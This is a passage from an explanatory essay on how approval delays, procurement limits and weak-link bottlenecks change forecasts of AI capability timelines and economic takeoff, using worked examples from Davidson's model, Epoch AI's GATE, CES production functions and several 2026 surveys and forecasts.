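Outside software, the measured effect on output has been small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

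The survey came out in February 2026, before most of this year's growth in revenue and agents, and J-curve effects could be hiding some early gains. But the same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by only 1.4% in total over the next three years. That is less than 0.5% a year, while Davidson's economic takeoff begins when the economy is growing at 5% a year.

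## What happens to forecasts when friction is added

Friction can delay AI or limit how much of it is adopted, and these affect a forecast very differently. Suppose a regulator takes 18 months to approve any AI model, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4 months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate a similar pace in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). The newest approved model is then 4.5 doublings behind the newest model, so the tasks it can complete are about 23 times shorter. If the best models can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, approved models can complete tasks that take about 7. A year later the figures are 1,280 hours and 57. Both have grown eightfold, so the delay keeps users behind but doesn't slow the rate at which their models improve.

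Suppose the regulator reviews each system quickly but has only enough staff to approve 20 a year, while the number of applications doubles each year.

| Year | Applications | Approvals | Still waiting | Years needed to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 5 | 160 | 20 | 220 | 11 |

This limit does lower the rate, because only 20 more systems come into use each year however fast developers work. The regulator could keep the best approved systems up to date by reviewing the newest first, but then it would never review many older applications.

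*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) includes both kinds of friction in one model. Adoption follows the logistic curve from the first section, so an approval delay moves the midpoint later, while a limit on approvals lowers the rate or the ceiling. Under Chen's midrange assumptions, AI could eventually do 60% of tasks and firms would adopt it for 80% of those, or 48% of all tasks.

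Chen offers the model as a stress test of the financial system, not a forecast. Its adoption curve depends only on the date, so an excellent AI model spreads no faster than a mediocre one, which is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth of Claude Code.

### Where friction enters the takeoff models

In Davidson's 2023 model, spending on AI pays for larger training runs, which let AI do more tasks, including some of the research behind the next generation of AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, the model suggests under a wide range of assumptions that AI could go from slightly speeding up research to replacing human researchers within a few years. They add that the result depends mostly on highly uncertain guesses about how far AI can automate research, and that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model.

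Davidson's capability measure allows up to a year for an organisation to install AI. A forecaster has to add any longer delay separately, and that delay wouldn't necessarily slow takeoff. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2028 and all of them in 2031.

| Delay between ability and use | AI does 20% of tasks | AI does all tasks | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
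| 2 years for every task | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years |
| 1 year for the first tasks, 6 for the last | 2029 | 2037 | 8 years |
| 3 years for the first tasks, 6 months for the last | 2031 | Mid-2031 | 6 months |

If every task is delayed by the same amount, takeoff happens later but no more slowly. Takeoff slows down if the tasks that AI masters last also take longest to approve, which might happen if they include flying airliners. In the last row, AI has become so good at helping organisations install it that the tasks it masters later catch up with those it mastered earlier. Takeoff is then six times as fast as it would be without friction.

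A fixed delay can slow progress itself if laboratories have to wait for income from customers. A laboratory might take 12 months to build each generation of AI and need the income from one to pay for the next. If customers can't pay until an 18-month review is over, a new generation arrives every 30 months instead of every 12. Real laboratories can use investors' money while they wait, unless slow sales discourage investors.

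Some figures from Genewein and colleagues give an idea of how much that could matter. They estimate that spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year, that each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, and that better algorithms make the computing go three times as far. Multiplied together, these raise "effective compute" about 11-fold a year. Suppose some milestone needs 1,000 times as much as today:

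years to the milestone = ln(1,000) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 11.25-fold | 2.9 |
| 1.5-fold | 6.75-fold | 3.6 |
| None | 4.5-fold | 4.6 |

Even if slow customers stopped all growth in spending, the milestone would be delayed by less than two years. The actual delay would probably be longer, because algorithm research also needs chips. But hospitals and ministries being slow to buy AI doesn't justify moving a forecast for the milestone from 2029 to 2045.

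Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links AI development to the whole economy. Investment buys computing power, computing power determines which tasks AI can do, and the resulting output pays for more investment. The main friction is the cost of building too quickly. For ordinary capital, such as factories and machinery, the formula is:

cost of expansion = expansion + a × expansion² / (2 × existing capital)

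The number a is roughly how many years the economy would need to double its capital without serious extra cost. If a is 2 and existing capital is 100, adding 10 in a year costs 11, adding 50 costs 75, and adding 100 costs 200. Expansion has no fixed limit, but each unit of capital costs more the faster the economy expands. The model includes a similar penalty for expanding the supply of chips.

Epoch AI's model does not include procurement delays. An imaginary planner makes all the decisions to benefit consumers, and can use AI for a task as soon as AI is able to do it. Epoch AI describes this as a benchmark with minimal market frictions, and leaves for later versions any rules that would reserve work for human lawyers or judges. The model also cannot represent a company keeping its best AI to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Users can make the planner unsure whether full automation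 is possible, which reduces investment.

These omissions make the economic takeoff in *GATE* look too fast, but another makes it look too slow. AI in the model can do people's jobs, but it can't speed up research outside AI, such as the search for better batteries. Adding a few years to the model's growth dates to account for procurement would therefore correct only the first error. It would also miss the effect of delays on investment, because output that arrives late can't pay for this year's chips.

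### Why a few slow tasks can limit the whole economy

Economists who expect AI to affect growth slowly often rely on "weak links", meaning tasks that hold back everything else because nothing can replace them. The usual way to describe this is with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

output = [sum of (share of task × (amount of task done)^((σ - 1)/σ))]^(σ/(σ - 1))

The elasticity, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, unlimited amounts of some tasks still give only limited output.

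With an elasticity of 0.5, both powers become -1 and the formula is much simpler. Suppose every task starts at 1, AI multiplies 80% of them by x, and the other 20% stay as they were:

output = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/x)

Output is 3.6 times its starting level if x is 10, 4.8 times if x is 100, and never more than 5 times, however large x is. This is the Amdahl's law formula from the first section, applied to a whole economy instead of the pension agency's software project.

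The formula doesn't depend on why the 20% of tasks don't improve. AI might be unable to do them, or the law might require a person to sign the form. A friction that AI can't get around therefore has the same effect on output as a permanent gap in its abilities.

The limit of five depends on the elasticity and on workers staying in their old jobs. If all the workers AI replaces move to the remaining 20% of tasks, five times as many people do each of those tasks, and the limit is five times as high.

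| Elasticity | Limit if workers stay put | Limit if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 times the start | 8.5 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 0.75 | 125 times | 625 times |

*GATE* lets users assume either that displaced workers move freely to other tasks or that none move, and calls the second assumption extremely conservative. Reality is presumably in between, since a displaced accountant can become a nurse, but retraining takes time. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is even more important and harder to measure. One study estimates an elasticity of about 0.4–0.5 between labour and capital, but that isn't the same as the elasticity between tasks, because firms can switch a task from labour to capital or back.

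A limit also doesn't show how fast the economy reaches it. If output rose fivefold in ten years, it would grow by about 17% a year, which would be extraordinary. The limit rises if AI gradually takes over the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, cutting the unimproved share from 20% to 5% raises the limit from 5 times initial output to 20 times. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

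### What the weak-links models predict

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model in which automation spreads at a pace the modeller chooses. Bottlenecks may limit growth, but growth can explode if AI fully automates both goods production and research. Friction that permanently kept AI out of one essential task could therefore prevent an explosion, while temporary friction would only delay it.

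In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the pace of automation as depending on research, which automation in turn speeds up. They calculate that if American firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, private businesses' total factor productivity (output relative to the capital and labour used) would have grown 87% less by 2023. Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have, so most of the benefit comes from moving more tasks to machines.

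They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates the way the computer industry did, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. That can't literally happen, but it shows that growth in the model speeds up without limit once the last weak links are gone.

Neither simulation models procurement or certification explicitly, but the historical data show when firms actually automated tasks, so they already include the delays that held back earlier machines. Subtracting from the 2.5% figure to account for slow institutions therefore probably counts some of the same friction twice. The computer-industry version includes too little friction, since most of the economy faces more approvals than computer makers do.

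The figures are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated, and they call this measurement "heroic". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted an earlier version as suggesting that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

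Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the main objection from the other side, that Jones's growth forecasts are too low. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but the blogger expects at least 30%, because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones allows. The economy doubles in under six years at 13% and in under three at 30%. The two disagree mainly about how long the weak links will last, which the CES formula doesn't determine.

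Economists' estimates differ widely even for the next ten years. Daron Acemoglu suggests that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Simon Bunel, using different data, get 0.7. Neither figure is close to an economic takeoff.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects weak links to delay the large gains but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate. He adds that weak links could make some dangers arrive sooner, because damage to a single essential link can do great harm.

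### What the forecasts put a date on

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its 2026 forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so slow adoption shouldn't affect them directly.

Friction affects one of the group's methods anyway, because that method uses AI companies' revenue. Suppose a forecaster expects such AI to exist by the time revenue reaches $10 trillion a year. If revenue is $100 billion now and triples every year, that takes 4.2 years. If friction halves revenue at every point, the forecast date is about eight months later. If friction slows growth to a doubling each year, the forecast becomes 6.6 years, even if the models are improving as fast as before. The forecast can also be too early if revenue surges because large companies have finished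 their security reviews and the forecaster mistakes that for a leap in ability.

AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers is even easier to misread. Its 2023 median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. For "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues write in their summary that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the 69-year gap partly a measure of friction. But elsewhere in the study they treat the gap as an effect of the question's wording.

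The survey's wording is the more convincing explanation for the gap between the two dates. The survey appears to define full automation by whether machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, not by whether employers have installed them. If so, the dates should be close together, because a machine that is better at every task in a job should be able to do the job. The date for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, in 2022, and no change in procurement or certification could account for that. The 2116 date is therefore not good evidence that friction will hold AI back for decades.

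The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition, under which AI has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records.

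The table compares these dates with others. The date for the AI Futures Project is the range Sarma and colleagues give for forecasters who share its general view. The date for Metaculus, a forecasting site, comes from its July 2026 list of questions on general AI.

| Forecast | What it dates | Central date | Would slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI as good as the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Only by reducing money or chips |
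| Metaculus | The first general AI system that meets the site's criteria | October 2032 | Only by reducing money or chips |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 | Only by reducing money or chips |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Slightly, if the panel waits to see AI in use |
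| Weak-links model, computer-industry version | Explosive growth in incomes | About 2060 | Yes |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Probably not, despite the name |

The first four forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so friction can't explain much of the gap of about 20 years between their dates. The definitions differ, and Metaculus's is easier to meet than many others, but the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

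### Can a delay cause a later jump?

A delay causes a jump only when it gets shorter. If every review takes 18 months, approved models stay 4.5 doublings behind the best models and improve at the same rate. If the regulator then cuts its reviews to 3 months and clears the models already waiting, the longest task that an approved model can do becomes about 13 times as long almost immediately. A limit on the number of approvals can build up a larger overhang, because the queue keeps growing until the limit is removed.

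The CES formula gives a rough idea of how much output could jump. Suppose output starts at 1, the elasticity is 0.5, and AI multiplies output by 20 in every task where people may use it.

| Share of tasks closed to AI | Output if workers stay put | Output if displaced workers move to the closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| 15% | 5.2 | 15.4 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 18.2 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 20 |
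| None | 20 | 20 |

If workers stay put and the last 20% of tasks open to AI at once, output rises almost fivefold. If 5% of tasks open each year instead, output grows by 25% in the first year and nearly doubles in the fourth. If displaced workers have already moved to the closed tasks, opening all of them raises output by only 60%. An economy that helps people change jobs would therefore gain more while the barriers last, and its output would jump much less when they end.

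The jump raises output no higher than it would have been without friction, but people still have to cope with several years of change in a single year.

Because AI is getting cheaper so quickly, delaying its adoption could create a much larger overhang, or stored-up productivity gain, than delaying earlier machines did. In Jones and Tonetti's account, a firm normally switches a task to a machine when the machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. If a rule blocks the switch for three years, and machines improve 3 percentage points a year faster than people, the machine is about 9% ahead when the rule ends. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. After three years, computing for the same task would cost at most 1/64 as much. Computing is only part of the cost of using AI, but the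 gain from allowing it could still be far larger than 9%.

The jump may be slower in practice because removing one obstacle often leaves others. Beijing held back the H200s that Washington had allowed, and clinics had no billing code for the AI eye test that the FDA had approved. If several barriers end at different times, removing one may have little visible effect. Even if they all ended together, thousands of organisations would want chips and engineers at once, and *GATE*'s expansion formula shows how expensive such rapid expansion can be.

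Electricity is the best historical test, and it gives the idea only partial support. American factories had a large overhang by the First World War, but the gains still took most of the 1920s to arrive.

At least one AI capability has spread much faster. Use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think, and nobody had to retrain staff or test a new process first.

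The pension agency could see both patterns. When its procurement ends, staff could start drafting letters with a far better model than the one they first requested, and their use of AI might jump within weeks. But the payment program would still need months of testing.
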